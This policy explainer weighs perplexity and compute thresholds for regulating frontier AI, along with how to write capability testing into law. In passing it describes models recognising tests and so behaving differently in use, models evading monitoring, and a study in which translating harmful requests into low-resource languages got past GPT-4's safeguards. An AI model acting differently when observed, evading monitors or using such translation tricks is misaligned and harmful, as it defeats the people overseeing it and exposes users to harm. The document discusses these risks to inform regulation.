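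A combined index is also a poor measure of particular dangers, since a specialised biology model could be dangerous despite a low score. It is more useful for identifying the models that are most capable overall, as the EU's definition of systemic risk requires.

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. Testers take a passage the model has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens:

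loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is about 1.15 and the perplexity about 3.2, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, for a loss of 0.68 and a perplexity of 2.0. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

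In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large amount of text, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. He put GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91. An OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

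Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss accounts for more efficient pretraining, since a developer that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute is treated the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought loss was a much better basis for thresholds than compute for this reason.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

Pachocki also proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but admits that he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Any particular limit is therefore partly a guess about which abilities appear at which loss.

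On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, expanded the idea into a broader proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. Its first principle is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They want the first limits to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

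OpenAI's proposal did not include a first limit, anyone to check compliance or any penalty, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Downes (2026) called it a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, since OpenAI did offer a measure and a condition for moving on, but legislators would have to supply nearly everything else. Pachocki, though, argued in September for mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce, according to The Rundown AI.

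### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index:

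| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. Loss would therefore have been a poor guide to progress in 2024. It has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.2, so it may be a better guide now.

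In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still rose 52% as fast as the best scores for open-weight reasoning models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading closed models behaved the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result would carry over neatly, especially if a cap left companies with no other way to improve.

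Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for instance by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), the forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because a single probability of zero makes the loss infinite. They think auditors would catch anything so obvious but might struggle to agree on what counts as cheating when a company has an ordinary reason for an unusual training method.

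Even when companies report losses honestly, the figures are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one company's software divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 130. Their losses per token would be 1.20 and 0.92. Davidmanheim warned that a naive comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit than OpenAI, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the curves are comparable for now, because each company measures loss on its own data.

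Finally, Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Companies would have a strong incentive to shift towards reinforcement learning, but it is less certain that this would make models more dangerous overall, and Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary.

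The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", while Kaplan wants to track loss along with models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Larsen and colleagues also favour a perplexity limit as part of a larger set of rules. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once if officials relaxed it.

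Loss is probably more useful to legislators as a figure developers must report than as a legal threshold. A company would have less reason to distort the figure if no other duty depended on it, and officials could see when pretraining was speeding up.

### Putting a test into law

A developer can't test a model before it exists, and can only partly predict what it will be able to do. Kaplan notes that researchers use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. They can't reliably forecast whether it will be capable of a specific dangerous task. A law can require tests at intervals during training and impose some duties once a test finds a dangerous capability. The duty to protect the model from theft has to start earlier, because someone could steal it before it is tested.

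Results also depend on how hard the testers try. If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If a law sets the threshold at a 50% success rate, a model may fall below it when testers allow one attempt and above it when they allow ten. Tools also affect the result, since a model that can search the internet and run code may finish a task it can't do with text alone.

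A developer that wants to stay below a threshold has a reason to test badly. Outside testers don't have that incentive, but they often have less access. The 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* suggested that the British government's testers had received only shallow access to that model, and warned that users with more time and later techniques might bring out abilities the testers had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let some outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so a good result may not reflect how they behave in use. A law would need to specify what tools and access testers get and the minimum number of attempts they must make.

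Companies also need to know beforehand whether the law covers them, and the EU's capability test in Article 51 is too vague for them to work that out. Naming a benchmark in the statute would be clearer, but the benchmark could soon become useless, as MMLU illustrates. It would be better for the statute to describe the ability and for an agency to publish the accepted tests and threshold scores some months before they apply.

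Publishing the actual test questions would let developers train on them, and some questions would be useful to people building weapons. The agency could publish sample questions and keep the real ones secret, as exam boards do. Developers could then practise, but they still wouldn't know their results in advance.

### Compute first, tests second

One compromise is to use compute only to decide which models need testing, then use the test results to help decide which safeguards each model needs. Heim and Koessler recommend this in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Companies have organised their own testing similarly. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which adjusts for better training methods, or after six months of improvements by other means. This kind of trigger moves with each new model, so nobody has to keep updating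 a fixed number.

A filter can only find dangerous models that pass through it. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, of which 12 are dangerous. A compute filter of 10^26 FLOP selects 30 models, including six of the dangerous ones, and the tests detect 90% of the dangerous models they cover:

share found = (6 ÷ 12) × 0.9 = 45%

Perfect tests would raise the share of dangerous models found to only 50%. If a filter of 10^24 FLOP selected 120 models, including 11 of the dangerous ones, the share found would be 82.5%, but officials would have to test four times as many models.

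The lower filter makes more sense now than it would have in 2023, because a filter of 10^26 would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Part of the explanation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, is that training a model to reason probably adds more ability per unit of computation than further pretraining does.

To keep the work manageable, officials could run cheap automated tests on every model above a low compute threshold and reserve uplift trials for models with worrying results. They could also test any model that scores highly on a public index, however little compute it took to train. Epoch AI combines its index with compute data to estimate how much training software has improved, and a regulator could use such estimates to decide when to lower the threshold. Caputo recommends more transparency because officials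 who can no longer rely on the size of the pretraining run need other information from developers.

### Followers without a testing body

Few countries can test the most capable models themselves. Small countries have a similar problem with new medicines, and many rely on larger regulators' assessments. Even the United Kingdom has had a procedure since January 2024 that lets its medicines regulator use approvals from the United States, the EU, Japan and several others, though it still makes the final decision itself. The fastest route under this procedure accepts only approvals from the previous two years.

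A follower could treat AI tests the same way by requiring every developer that sells a model in its market to file the results it has given to an approved foreign authority. Two years would be far too long for AI, so the follower might accept results for six months and require new ones whenever the developer gives the model new tools or further training.

A follower that relies on foreign tests faces several obstacles. Foreign authorities may keep results about weapons secret and disclose only that a model passed. The model sold locally might have weaker filters than the one tested. The tests may also miss local languages. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and for 79% of the requests at least one translation got past GPT-4's safeguards. Later models have better safeguards, but a follower can check for this weakness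 with a few fluent speakers and a modest budget, and should probably do so before attempting any biology tests.

A country could spend even less by relying on developers' classifications and applying extra duties to any model whose developer had placed it above a threshold in its own safety framework. This would give companies a reason to set those thresholds higher or test less thoroughly, and companies without a framework would escape the duties. A country that does this should also cover any model that a foreign authority has found dangerous, however its developer classified it.

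Several small countries could share a testing team. The international network of AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024 with Kenya and Singapore among its members, has run joint tests in several languages. A shared team could test how models behave in its members' languages and with local services, and leave most of the expensive weapons-related testing to larger authorities. Each country would still need a law that defines what happens when a model fails a test, because a foreign test result has no legal effect by itself.
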